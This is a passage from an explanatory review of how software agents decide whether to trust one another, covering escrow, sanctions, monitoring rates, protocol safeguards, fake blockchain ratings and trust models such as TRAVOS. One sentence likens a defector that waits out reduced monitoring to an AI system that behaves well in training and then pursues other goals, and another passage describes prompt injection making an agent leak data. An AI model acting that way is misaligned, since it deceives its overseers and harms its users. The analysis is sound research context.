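These thresholds don't account for how Y reacts to the escrow agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that control can make a trustee more or less reliable, and so increase or decrease even strict trust. Escrow could make Y more willing to do the work, since Y can no longer keep the 40 without doing it, or less willing, for example if Y puts customers who pay in advance first.

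This second effect can leave X worse off even though escrow lowers the threshold. Suppose Y would deliver with a probability of 0.73 if X paid directly, but only 0.60 if escrow made Y wait for its money. Although 0.60 is well above the escrow threshold of 0.42, X would earn 31 on average with escrow and 33 without it. X should therefore compare the two arrangements with each other as well as with doing the job itself.

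Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish "pushing or influencing control", which aims to prevent violations and mistakes, from control that prevents damage once they have happened. A fine that Y pays to a marketplace is influencing control. It may raise p, but X still loses 60 if Y fails. A refund or a backup supplier limits the damage even if Y doesn't care about punishment.

Sanctions won't deter some agents. Luck and colleagues point out that a punishment affects an agent's decision only if it hinders one of that agent's goals. If Y can close its account and return under a new name, a bad mark on the old account hardly hinders it.

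### Sanctions and competence in simulated markets

Control is especially useful when X has no record to go on. *Trust decision-making in multi-agent systems* (Burnett, Norman and Sycara, 2011) considers societies in which agents come and go too often for stable trust to form. If everyone starts with too little trust to deal with anyone else, nobody gains the experience that would build it. The paper's model lets an agent weigh explicit incentives, monitoring and reputation as controls when it decides whether to delegate. In a simulation of such a society, the model supported delegation even when trust was low.

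In the escrow example, if X puts a new supplier's chance of delivering at 0.5, it won't pay in advance but will pay through escrow. Each order then gives X evidence about the supplier. But ten deliveries under escrow are much stronger evidence that the supplier can clean data than that it would still deliver if X had paid in advance.

*Trust and Normative Control in Multi-Agent Systems* (Urbano, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2012) tested trust and sanctions separately and together. In its simulated market, 80 buyers and 120 suppliers traded for 80 rounds, and each experiment ran 30 times. Suppliers could fail because they lacked the ability to do the job, or they could betray a buyer by dropping its contract for a more attractive one.

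Low-integrity suppliers considered doing this half the time, and high-integrity suppliers one time in ten. They then weighed the gain, minus any sanction, against the value of their relationship with the buyer. Buyers that used trust considered suppliers' records when choosing among them. Buyers that also used sanctions followed Das and Teng's idea and set larger penalties for suppliers they trusted less. These are the results when suppliers varied in integrity.

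| What buyers used | Contracts fulfilled | Failures of ability | Betrayals | Share of opportunities to betray that suppliers took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70.8% | 26.5% | 2.8% | 21.7% |
| Sanctions only | 72.1% | 26.2% | 1.7% | 13.2% |
| Trust only | 83.3% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Both | 84.6% | 11.0% | 4.4% | 14.3% |

(The paper prints 18.0 per cent for ability failures in the last row, but the outcomes add up to 100 only if the figure is 11.0.)

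Sanctions alone added 1.3 percentage points to the share of fulfilled contracts, trust alone added 12.5, and the two together added 13.8, which is exactly their sum. This fits the additive view, because the two dealt with different problems. Records steered buyers away from incompetent suppliers, whom penalties could not improve, while penalties discouraged suppliers from dropping contracts they were able to fulfil. Buyers that used both also managed with much lighter penalties, averaging 0.096 on the simulation's scale instead of 0.230.

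Buyers that relied on trust suffered about twice as many betrayals as buyers that used no mechanism at all. Trusting buyers chose the same good suppliers, so each of those suppliers held more contracts that it could drop when a better offer arrived. Urbano and colleagues regard this as a bias of their model, but popular suppliers in a real market could cause the same problem.

In the simulation, adding sanctions to trust raised the share of fulfilled contracts from 78.3 to 80.8 per cent when suppliers had low integrity, but made no significant difference when they had high integrity. The size of these effects depends on rules that the researchers took from theories of betrayal in organisations and did not fit to data. The share of fulfilled contracts also leaves out the cost of drafting and enforcing sanctions, so the simulation can't show whether the gain is worth that cost.

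### Trust as checking less often

Checking takes effort too. X might have to compare hundreds of records with their originals to find out whether Y did honest work. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) built a theory of trust around this effort. In their model, an agent trusts its partner when it stops checking every action and does so only occasionally.

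The model is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. A game lasts 50 rounds on average, and in the standard version a player must give up 0.25 to learn what its partner did.

| Strategy | What the player does | When it pays to check |
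|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates whatever happens | Never |
| Always defect | Defects whatever happens | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperation | Plays tit-for-tat until its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, then simply cooperates | Every round at first, then one round in four at random |
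| Trust-based defection | Cooperates until it has won its partner's trust, then always defects | Until it starts defecting |

If a trust-based cooperator catches its partner defecting, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

Over exactly 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each, because they check on each other every round and each check lowers their payoff. Two trust-based cooperators earn about 46 each. A trust-based defector that meets a trust-based cooperator defects about four times before a check exposes it, and ends with roughly 10, far less than it would have earned by continuing to cooperate.

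The result reverses if the cooperator becomes careless and checks only one round in fifty. The defector then earns about 64, compared with 49 for continuing to cooperate. With these payoffs, betrayal earns more than cooperation when checks are rarer than about one round in 29.

Han and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 players that tended to copy whoever was earning more. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 0.3. At higher costs, populations spent most of their time defecting. An intermediate rate of checking worked best, because frequent checks wasted money and rare ones let defectors spread. When checks cost little but trusting players rarely used them, making trust-based strategies available reduced cooperation.

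Short relationships with a lot at stake were the most dangerous. In games of about 20 rounds with payoffs a thousand times larger, trust-based defection was by far the most common strategy and trust-based cooperation almost disappeared. With more rounds, the gains from cooperating could make up for an occasional betrayal. The defector in the model knows exactly when the other player will relax, while a real supplier would have to guess, so the model overstates the trusting player's disadvantage in this respect.

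Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, extended the model to games with less temptation to defect. In a Stag Hunt, for example, a player does best to cooperate if its partner does, but loses out by cooperating alone. Trust-based cooperation remained common in these games, but it increased cooperation mainly where temptation was high. In the Stag Hunt, players that always cooperated did well without losing any payoff to checks on their partners.

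Trust-based strategies also increased cooperation in the Stag Hunt once players sometimes defected by accident. After a single error, two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for a long time, while a trust-based cooperator often doesn't notice the error and so doesn't retaliate. A buyer that spot-checks may likewise keep a good supplier after a single lapse. Perret and colleagues did not let players regain trust after losing it, so the errors that a check catches probably do more damage than they need to.

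Their definition lets an observer measure trust by counting checks, without knowing what the agent believes. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction*, propose using it to measure people's trust in AI. The 2025 paper also compares the trust-based defector to an AI system that behaves well during training but pursues other goals once its developers watch it less closely.

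But an agent can check less for reasons other than trust. X may stop inspecting Y's files because X's owner has cut the inspection budget, or because an insurer now covers the loss. In the second case, control has replaced trust in Y, yet a count of checks would show more trust. Counting checks works best as a measure of trust when the stakes and the cost of checking stay the same.

### How often should X check?

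Suppose X orders one file from Y every week and pays 8 for each file it inspects. Y starts out honest, but before each order there is a 1 in 120 chance that it turns dishonest and delivers bad files, each costing X 60, until X catches it. If X inspects a random share q of the files, it pays an average of 8q per order for inspections and loses about 0.5/q per order to cheating.

| Share of files inspected | Inspections | Cheating | Total cost per order |
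|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| One in four | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| One in ten | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The best share of files to inspect is the square root of (chance of turning dishonest × loss per bad file ÷ cost of an inspection), which here is one in four. If the loss per bad file were four times as large, X should check twice as often. X must also choose files unpredictably, because a dishonest supplier that knew which files X would open could cheat on the others.

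Burgess arrives at a different square root in promise theory. In his account, trust has two parts: an assessment of how reliable Y is, and a rate at which X keeps checking. X compares Y's assessed trustworthiness with a benchmark from its own side of the exchange, subtracts the risk it is willing to accept, and checks at the rate

√(2 × (benchmark − trustworthiness − accepted risk) / ρ),

where ρ is a scaling factor for how involved X is. With a benchmark of 1, a trustworthiness of 0.73, an accepted risk of 0.09 and ρ set to 1, the rate is 0.6. If Y's trustworthiness falls to 0.19, the gap that remains is four times as large and X checks twice as often. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison means anything.

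Burgess bases the formula on an analogy with energy in physics, in which the effort of checking grows with the square of the rate. This may suit a sensor that needs more effort to sample faster, but not X, which pays the same 8 for each file it opens. The formula also has no separate terms for the size of the loss or the price of a check, so X's owner would have to include both in the accepted risk and the scaling factor.

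The two approaches conflict most over a supplier with an excellent record. Under Burgess's rule, X can stop checking once Y's trustworthiness reaches the benchmark, or once X accepts the whole gap between the two as risk. In Han and colleagues' model, a trust-based defector would build up such a record and then exploit it. Burgess's rule is reasonable for a supplier with nothing to gain from cheating, such as a thermometer or a well-tested library. If the supplier can profit from X's inattention, X should keep checking at a low rate, however good the record is.

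### What six safeguards leave at risk

Companies now build safeguards into protocols, the shared rules that agents with different owners use to find, message and pay one another. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts these safeguards into six types. In the dataset purchase, each type leaves X with a different loss.

| Safeguard | What it gives X | What X can still lose |
|---|---|---|
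| Claim | Y's own description of its skills | The full 60, since nobody has checked the description |
| Brief | A signed credential, for example from an auditor | The full 60 if Y fails anyway or the credential is out of date |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that Y ran the agreed process | 20 if X pays only for a valid proof and none arrives; 60 if the agreed process was the wrong one |
| Stake | A deposit that Y forfeits if it fails | 60 minus whatever part of the deposit goes to X |
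| Reputation | Ratings from Y's earlier customers | The full 60 on this order, although Y may lose later customers |
| Constraint | Limits on what Y can access or do | The full 60 if Y delivers nothing, but less from other harm, such as a stolen customer list |

If Y fails to deliver, only a deposit that X can collect or a payment that depends on proof reduces X's loss. Constraints protect X from harm beyond the failed order.

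Deterring Y takes a deposit larger than what Y would gain by cheating, while compensating X takes one that covers what X would lose, and these amounts may differ. If Y could sell X's customer list for 1,000, a deposit of 60 would compensate X for a missing file but wouldn't deter Y from stealing the list. A deposit of 160 would cover X's whole loss on the urgent job, but Y would have to tie up 160 to earn 40. Hu and Rong warn that large deposits favour rich agents. Large deposits also make Y vulnerable to X, because if X receives the deposit whenever a job fails, X has a reason to report failures that never happened.

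Hu and Rong think ratings are particularly fragile for agents that run on language models. Someone can hide instructions in the text that such an agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Y might have a perfect record and still leak X's data because of a sentence planted in the file it is cleaning. X could learn little about that danger from Y's record, but a constraint that stops Y from sending data anywhere except back to X would still prevent the leak.

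One paper concludes that no single safeguard is enough and recommends four tiers of protection that become stricter as the possible harm grows. An agent that just reads public data needs only claims and credentials. Small, reversible payments need signed instructions and modest deposits. For high-stakes work, the paper recommends proofs or independent validation, and deposits or insurance that match the worst possible loss. Life-critical work also needs human oversight. Ratings may help rank suppliers at the higher tiers but should not replace proof.

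Existing protocols cover only parts of this list. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets Y publish a card describing its skills and exchange secure messages with X, but it requires no deposit, rating or proof of correct work. X could find Y and order from it through A2A and still have all 60 at risk. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, adds a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The record protects X's owner if X spends money without permission, but it doesn't show that Y cleaned the data or that buying from Y was a good idea.

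Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for keeping public records about agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Its designers want security to be proportional to the value at risk, so a medical diagnosis would get more protection than a pizza order. One registry identifies agents, another collects customers' ratings, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

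In practice, the ratings have been easy to fake. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains, from the standard's launch in January 2026 to mid-May. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, the cheapest of the three, a single rating costing about a quarter of a cent was typically enough to lift an agent's average above 90 out of 100. The median agent there had received about 70 cents in payments, some 259 times the cost of that rating.

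Xiong and colleagues also traced where reviewers' accounts got their first funds, and flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably belonging to coordinated groups. A shared source of funds does not prove coordination, but many of these groups also gave long series of agents the same scores and labels. The registry for independent checks, which would have given X stronger evidence, was not yet operating on any of the three blockchains.

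Even genuine ratings can mislead, because an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs (*Intelligent AI Delegation*, 2026). X would do better to count only ratings from customers who can show that they paid Y for similar work. The standard allows this but doesn't require it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests linking each claim to a record that others can check, for example a payment to its transaction or a service to a signed delivery receipt. A receipt would prove that X got a file, but not that the file was clean.

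One proposal is to let agents write and enforce their own contracts. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview published by the British research funding agency ARIA, the researcher Samuele Marro describes language-model agents that negotiated agreements and turned them into smart contracts. These are programs on a blockchain that move money automatically when certain conditions hold. Marro says this lets agents set up enforcement that nobody can undermine.

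A smart contract could hold X's 40 and return it if Y missed the deadline, so no escrow agent could steal it. This works well when the program can test the condition, such as whether a file arrived by Friday. The program can't tell whether Y corrected the right misspellings unless X and Y can turn "clean" into an exact test. If they can't, somebody has to inspect the file and report the result, and the contract will pay out even if the report is false. X could therefore lose the 40 because of the inspector, much as it could have lost it to the escrow agent.

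## How is an agent that reasons about trust built?

Contracts and checks can limit what X loses, but to choose among them X has to estimate how likely Y is to deliver. An agent that reasons about trust makes this estimate from the evidence it collects, decides whether to rely on Y, finds out what happened and revises the estimate for next time.

| Step | Data X needs | Rule X needs |
|---|---|---|
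| Gather evidence | Its log of past orders, network records, other buyers' reports | Which past orders are similar enough to count |
| Form beliefs | The same evidence, sorted by what it is about | How to turn counts into estimates of Y's competence, willingness and opportunity |
| Compare | The payoffs of hiring each supplier and of working alone | Pick the best average result, within any limit on losses |
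| Delegate | The agreed terms | Which message or payment creates the commitment |
| Observe | The file, its arrival time, a sample of checked records | A test of whether the file meets the terms |
| Explain | Outage logs, cancellations, the errors found | How to match a failure to a cause |
| Update | The result and its cause | Which estimate to change, and by how much |

Suppose Y has delivered eight of X's ten earlier orders, and X puts Y's chance of delivering at 0.75. Hiring Y would bring X 35 on average, compared with 25 from a rival supplier at 0.65 and 20 from doing the job alone, so X pays Y. The file arrives on time, but X checks fifty records and finds the day and month swapped in twenty of them, which makes the data useless. The network was up and Y did not drop the job, so X records a failure of competence. X's estimate falls to 0.69, still above the threshold of 0.6, so X will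 hire Y again but spell out the date format in the order.

Comparing the payoffs is simple arithmetic. Turning a log into beliefs and finding out why a job failed are much harder, and designers have approached both tasks in very different ways.

### Marsh's two formulas

Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), contains one of the earliest designs that a programmer could build into an agent. It distinguishes how trusting an agent X is in general (basic trust), how much X trusts another agent Y overall (general trust), and how much X trusts Y in a particular situation (situational trust). Each is a number from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excluded +1 because it would represent blind trust, which he did not count as trust because it involves no thought about the other party.

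X calculates its situational trust in Y as

utility × importance × general trust

and cooperates if the result is higher than a cooperation threshold, which is

perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + general trust) × importance.

X estimates its general trust in Y from how much it trusted Y in similar past situations. An optimistic agent takes the highest of these values, a pessimistic one the lowest, and a realistic one the average. Suppose the past values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and X sets utility at 0.6, importance at 0.8, risk at 0.4 and competence at 0.8.

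| X's disposition | General trust | Situational trust | Threshold | Does X hire Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.27 | No |
| Realist | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Optimist | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.19 | Yes |

Marsh added importance because he thought utility alone left out something subjective. But importance multiplies both the trust and the threshold, so unless it is zero it cancels out and can't affect the decision. He also gives a version for urgent jobs that divides the threshold by importance, and there importance does affect the decision.

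Negative trust values cause worse problems. Suppose X distrusts a supplier Y at −0.7, rates Y's competence at only 0.2, and puts the risk at 0.5. Situational trust is then −0.34, which is above the threshold of −0.8, so X hires Y despite considering it both incompetent and untrustworthy. Marsh published tables of such cases, called some of the results nonsensical, and suggested removing general trust from the threshold. That would fix this example by raising the threshold to 2, so X would refuse.

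A more basic difficulty is that nothing X observes could show that a general trust of 0.7 is wrong, because 0.7 is not a probability that X could compare with how often Y delivers.

### Counting kept and broken agreements

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, took the probability route. Their model, TRAVOS, adapts Gambetta's definition of trust as a subjective probability. X records every past agreement with Y as kept or broken, and assumes that Y keeps its agreements with some fixed probability that X doesn't know. Before they have had any dealings, X treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each result then changes how likely the different values are. After m kept agreements and n broken ones, X's beliefs form a curve called a beta distribution, whose average is

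(m + 1) / (m + n + 2).

Eight deliveries and two failures give an estimate of 9/12, or 0.75. This is a little below the raw success rate of 0.8 because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.5. The prior has less effect as the number of orders grows.

TRAVOS also calculates X's confidence, which is the probability that Y's true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, X's confidence after ten orders is 0.58. If Y had delivered 80 orders out of 100, X's confidence would be about 0.99. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model has no separate number for confidence.

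When its confidence is too low, X asks other buyers for their counts and adds them to its own. The sum is as good as first-hand experience if Y treats all its customers alike and the other buyers report honestly, but X can't safely assume either. If a friend of Y claims ninety deliveries and no failures, X's estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.97.

TRAVOS therefore checks how accurate an adviser's earlier opinions were. X finds the occasions when this adviser gave a similarly high opinion of a supplier, looks at what happened when X dealt with those suppliers, and estimates how likely the new opinion is to be accurate. The less likely that is, the closer TRAVOS moves the opinion to complete ignorance. If the friend's opinion has only a 0.2 chance of being accurate, the ninety deliveries count as only about one delivery and 0.4 of a failure, and X's estimate stays at 0.75.

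Teacy and colleagues tested this on 101 simulated suppliers, whose reliability ran from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and 20 advisers. They compared TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System, which ignores opinions far from the average. In groups that included liars, TRAVOS's errors were never larger than those of the Beta system, and they shrank as the buyer learned about each adviser. But when all 20 advisers lied, both systems did worse than a buyer that guessed 0.5 for every supplier.

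Bad advice could also hurt buyers with their own experience. When half the advisers lied and the buyer had dealt with each adviser only ten times, listening to them temporarily made its estimates worse than using its own records alone. This problem disappeared with twenty dealings per adviser.

### Late files and broken promises

TRAVOS treats a file that arrives an hour late the same as one that never arrives, which Teacy and colleagues accept is a simplification. X could instead record the terms of each agreement alongside what was done, and estimate how likely each kind of departure from the terms is.

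Suppose X has placed 20 orders, each due on a Friday. Y delivered 14 on time and 4 a day late, and never delivered the other 2. If an order is a day late, X loses 5 on the ordinary job but the full 100 on the urgent one.

| What X records | Average result, ordinary job | Average result, urgent job |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether Y kept the terms | 30 | 0 |
| How Y departed from them | 49 | 20 |

With the cruder record, X underestimates Y on both jobs. On the urgent job, the finer record shows that hiring Y is exactly as good as working alone. But X needs more data for the finer record, since Y may depart from different terms in different ways. For example, if Y is often late on Fridays, X can infer little from that about whether Y will be late on Mondays.

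Kalia, Zhang and Singh's *Güven* gets its evidence from ordinary emails. Software looks for commitments in them and works out whether the debtor kept each one. Each kept commitment adds to the positive evidence about the debtor, each violated one adds to the negative evidence, and trust is the positive share of the total. This resembles TRAVOS, except that the starting evidence and the weight of each outcome vary between trustors, and the model learns them from the trust that each person reports. Suppose X's owner starts with one unit of each kind of evidence and counts a violation three times as heavily as a kept promise. Eight deliveries and two failures then give 9/16, or 0.56, instead of the 0.75 that equal weights would give.

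For Kalia's *The Semantic Interpretation of Trust in Multiagent Interactions*, 30 people read emails from the energy company Enron, along with some invented ones, and rated how much the correspondents trusted each other. The paper's model predicted these ratings better with weights learned separately for each reader than with one fixed set. This is evidence about how people judge others, not about who is reliable. X should use the 0.56 to predict whether its owner will complain about Y. The 0.75 is better for predicting whether Y will deliver, and only that figure belongs in Coleman's rule.

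### Why did Y fail?

In Kalia and colleagues' model, a violation lowers the creditor's trust whether or not the debtor was responsible, because messages don't reveal an agent's private beliefs and goals. TRAVOS doesn't account for causes either. But the cause of a failure can affect how likely the agent is to fail again.

| Why Y failed twice | Evidence that bears on the next order | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
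| X doesn't know | 8 kept, 2 broken | 0.75 |
| Network outages, and the network has since been repaired | 8 kept, 0 broken | 0.90 |
| Y left for better offers | 8 kept, 2 broken | 0.75 |

If outages caused both failures, the failures aren't evidence about Y's skill or willingness, and the repair means they won't happen again. X can leave them out, which raises its estimate to 0.90. If Y left for better offers, it may well do so again, so both failures still count and the estimate stays at 0.75. Both estimates are above the ordinary job's threshold of 0.6, but only 0.90 is above the urgent job's threshold of 0.8. On the urgent job, X should hire Y at 0.90 and expect 40 on average. At 0.75 it would expect only 10 from hiring Y and should do the work itself.

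X's forecast should depend on whether the cause of the failure is still there, regardless of whose fault it was. If nobody had repaired the network, outages would threaten the next order too, and X should stay near 0.75 even though Y was blameless. Y could also be entirely to blame for a failure that can't recur, such as one caused by a date-handling bug that Y has since fixed. X needs to decide who was at fault only when it considers demanding its money back.

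Y gains by blaming the network, so X should check Y's explanation against a source that Y doesn't control, such as the network operator's log. If X has only Y's word and thinks each excuse is as likely to be false as true, X's forecast is about 0.82. That is just enough for the urgent job, so Y could win an order it doesn't deserve with an unsupported excuse.

### Judging a stranger

TRAVOS gives every unknown supplier the same trust value of 0.5 until X deals with it or hears from someone who has. People can do better than this with strangers. For example, in an unfamiliar town they rely on a bus driver to drive the bus without knowing anything about that driver's record.

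In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues built software agents that judge strangers by category. They borrowed two terms from Bacharach and Gambetta, "krypta" for the hidden qualities that determine how well an agent performs and "manifesta" for the visible signs of those qualities. A sign shows which category an agent belongs to, and the category gives a range for each hidden quality. In their medical example, someone who shows the signs of a top-grade surgeon has a manual skill between 85 and 100. Other signs reveal temperament, such as whether the person is cautious or distracted.

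The buyer compares these ranges with what the task requires, drops anyone whose categories don't fit, and scores the rest with a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a diagram of boxes joined by weighted links, which combines the numbers entered at the bottom into a single value for trust. Abilities and past experience have a weight of 1.0 and dispositions a weight of 0.5 in the trustee's score. The final result combines that score, with a weight of 1.0, and circumstances, with a weight of 0.5. Each box has a plain meaning, so X's owner could see whether a supplier scored badly because of its skill or because of a failing network. Designers can also remove a branch of the map to see how much it contributes.

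Falcone and colleagues did this in a simulation with 100 trustees. In each of 200 rounds, buyers received a medical task and chose a trustee to do it. A score of 1 meant choosing the trustee who would do best. Depending on the setting, circumstances could raise or lower a result by up to 5, 10 or 20 per cent, or not at all. The researchers ran each setting 30 times. These are the average scores for a dental operation.

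| What the buyer used | No influence | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Past results | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Signs | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Signs and past results | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Signs and circumstances | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Signs mainly helped buyers choose faster. Buyers with only past results tried all hundred trustees before settling on the best. When the task called for a dentist, buyers that also used signs looked only at suitable dentists and found the best after about 25 rounds. Signs alone were never enough, because they couldn't show which of several good dentists was the best. They helped less when the task didn't call for a particular speciality. For an infection that any kind of doctor might treat, buyers that combined signs with past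 results took about 75 rounds to settle.

Tracking circumstances separately improved buyers' scores when circumstances had a large effect. When the effect was 20 per cent, buyers that used all three kinds of information scored 0.93, compared with 0.86 for those that ignored circumstances. When it was 5 per cent, the extra information lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.93. The map gave circumstances the same weight however little they mattered, so buyers passed over better dentists for ones in slightly better conditions.

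The simulation's assumptions favoured signs. Signs were always honest, and buyers knew all the categories in advance and the circumstances exactly. Falcone and colleagues also describe the method that used only past results as naive. In a real market, Y could display a badge it hasn't earned. Suppose suppliers with a genuine badge deliver nine times in ten and those with a fake one three times in ten. Once half the badges are fake, a stranger with a badge delivers 60 per cent of the time, and X gains nothing by hiring one.

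Agents can also learn categories for themselves. Falcone and colleagues cite work by Burnett, Norman and Sycara in which agents form stereotypes from experience with known partners and apply them to newcomers. These agents don't need a ready-made list of categories, but a mistaken stereotype can last a long time. If X has bad luck with two suppliers from one region and then avoids the region, it will never see the evidence that would correct the stereotype.

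### When the trustee is a person

Software sometimes has to decide how far to rely on people. In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) studies "artificial trust", a machine's belief about how trustworthy someone is for a given task. In one example, a person normally drives a car and follows a program's instructions, but the program takes over in dangerous situations. The program therefore has to predict whether the driver will obey a warning not to change lanes, which depends partly on how much the driver trusts the program.

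Mayer, Davis and Schoorman explained a person's trustworthiness in terms of ability, benevolence and integrity. Centeio Jorge tested whether a machine could detect these qualities from people's behavior. 54 people spent ten minutes in a simulated supermarket, fetching products for two simple software agents. An honest delivery earned 10 points for the player and 10 for the team. A player who falsely reported a delivery still earned 10 points but lost the team 5, and giving up took 5 points from both. Afterwards, the players rated their own trustworthiness.

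| Self-rating | Behaviour in the game | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trustworthiness towards one agent | Share of that agent's requests fulfilled | 0.5 |
| Benevolence towards that agent | Share of successful deliveries that went to it | 0.3 |
| Ability | Time per delivery | −0.2 |
| Ability | Moves per delivery | 0.0 |
| Integrity | Honesty about deliveries | 0.1 |
| Integrity | Not giving up | 0.0 |

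Only the correlation for overall trustworthiness was at all strong, and the scoring may have produced part of it. A request counted as unfulfilled if the player chose to help the other agent instead, and the overall rating included goodwill towards the agent that made the request. A player who preferred that agent would have scored high on both fulfilment and overall trustworthiness. The game was also a poor test of integrity, because almost everyone reported honestly and finished what they started.

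Centeio Jorge concluded that the players' choices depended more on weighing rewards against time and effort than on their relationship to the agents. The rest of the research therefore models people by their competence and willingness for each task, much as Castelfranchi and Falcone do. One result is a planning table that lists both qualities for every human and machine on the team, along with outside conditions that could interfere. In two interviews and a focus group, experts discussed the table using a search-and-rescue scenario and thought it could help people plan and explain who does what. These discussions did not test whether teams perform better with the table.

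In another experiment, participants worked with two virtual robots in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. One robot divided the tasks according to what the participant had said they were willing to do, while the other divided the effort equally. Participants wanted the robots to respect their preferences when a task was not critical, but they cared more about efficiency in urgent work. Those who could change the plan also seemed more engaged and proactive than those who couldn't.

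The robot learned about willingness by asking. This is much easier than inferring it from behaviour, but it works best when people have no reason to lie. A teammate who would rather not carry supplies can say so, but Y has 40 to gain by telling X that it intends to finish the job.

A low rating can also do more harm to a person than to a program. Centeio Jorge notes that people reasonably fear losing jobs or loans if a system classifies them as untrustworthy. If they can see the reasons for a rating, they at least have a chance to challenge it.

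### Where the estimates fail

All these methods work poorly when there is little data. X's estimate for a stranger, 0.5, is below its threshold, but a trial order can still be worthwhile. The first order would leave X with 10 on average, instead of the 20 it would get by working alone. But there is a 50% chance that the stranger delivers, in which case X's estimate rises to 0.67 and each further order brings about 7 more than working alone. X breaks even if it expects to place three more orders, and gains if it expects to place more.

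Splitting trust into several beliefs makes the shortage worse. If X started each of Castelfranchi and Falcone's four factors at 0.5, its degree of trust in a stranger would be 0.06. After ten perfect deliveries it would be 0.71, compared with 0.92 if X had kept a single count. X could instead start each factor at about 0.84, so that the product is 0.5, but those values would reflect the programmer's choice of prior rather than anything X knows about the factors.

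A new name also lets Y escape a bad record. After ten failures in a row its score would be 0.08, but as a newcomer it would get 0.5. X can give newcomers a lower starting score, but then honest newcomers are trusted less too. Y could also buy an account with a good record. Or Y's owner might keep the name and replace the software behind it, so that the record describes a program that no longer runs.

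TRAVOS adapts slowly to such changes because it assumes that behaviour stays the same over time. Suppose Y has delivered 80 orders without a failure and then never delivers again. X would pay for 53 failed orders before its estimate dropped to 0.6. If X counted only the last ten orders, it would stop after four failures. Kalia and colleagues include such a memory window in Güven. But ten perfect results give an estimate of only 0.92, so X could never rely on Y for a job that requires 0.95.

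Some partners behave well only while little is at stake. Hazard and Singh, in *Intertemporal Discount Factors as a Measure of Trustworthiness in Electronic Commerce*, propose measuring how much an agent values future gains compared with immediate ones, and prove that under fairly general assumptions this is a direct measure of its trustworthiness. Suppose X pays Y 40 for each order, and each order costs Y 30 to complete. Y could save the 30 by cheating, but it would lose X's future orders, each worth a profit of 10. Y does better to be honest if it values a profit one order later at 75 per cent or more of the same profit now. If X then places one order ten times as large, cheating saves Y 300, and Y does better to be honest only if it values the later profit at 97 per cent or more of the same profit now.

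A supplier at 90 per cent would therefore deliver every small order and cheat on the large one. After fifty small orders, TRAVOS would estimate its reliability at 0.98. Those orders can show X only that Y is patient enough for small ones. Marsh's rule of using only similar situations would help if the amount at stake counts towards similarity. X could also increase the size of its orders gradually, so that no single order is worth much more to Y than their future business.

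An agent's trust can change the behaviour that the agent is trying to predict. In *A Model of Trust, Moods, and Emotions in Multiagent Systems*, Kalia, Ajmeri and colleagues (2014) found that an agent's earlier trust and mood affect whether it keeps its commitments. Centeio Jorge argues that teammates may act differently once they notice how much a machine trusts them.

Suppose Y delivers to 80 per cent of customers who pay in advance but only 55 per cent of those who pay on delivery. X always pays on delivery, so the delivery rate in its log settles at 0.55. That rate seems to confirm that paying in advance would be a mistake, but X earns 33 on average and would earn 40 if it paid in advance. To discover this, X has to record the terms it offered as well as whether Y delivered, and occasionally try different terms.

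## Do language-model agents rely on one another sensibly?

TRAVOS and similar designs follow rules that a programmer wrote, so anyone who knows the formula can work out how they will treat a supplier. An agent that runs on a large language model usually has no such formula. It generates a decision from a description of its situation, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how it treats its partners.

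We learn more from these experiments when the agent has something to lose. If X rates Y eight out of ten and nothing depends on the rating, we learn how X describes Y but not whether X would pay Y 40 in advance. The most any agent below could lose was points in a game, and several could lose nothing.

### Paying to check a teammate

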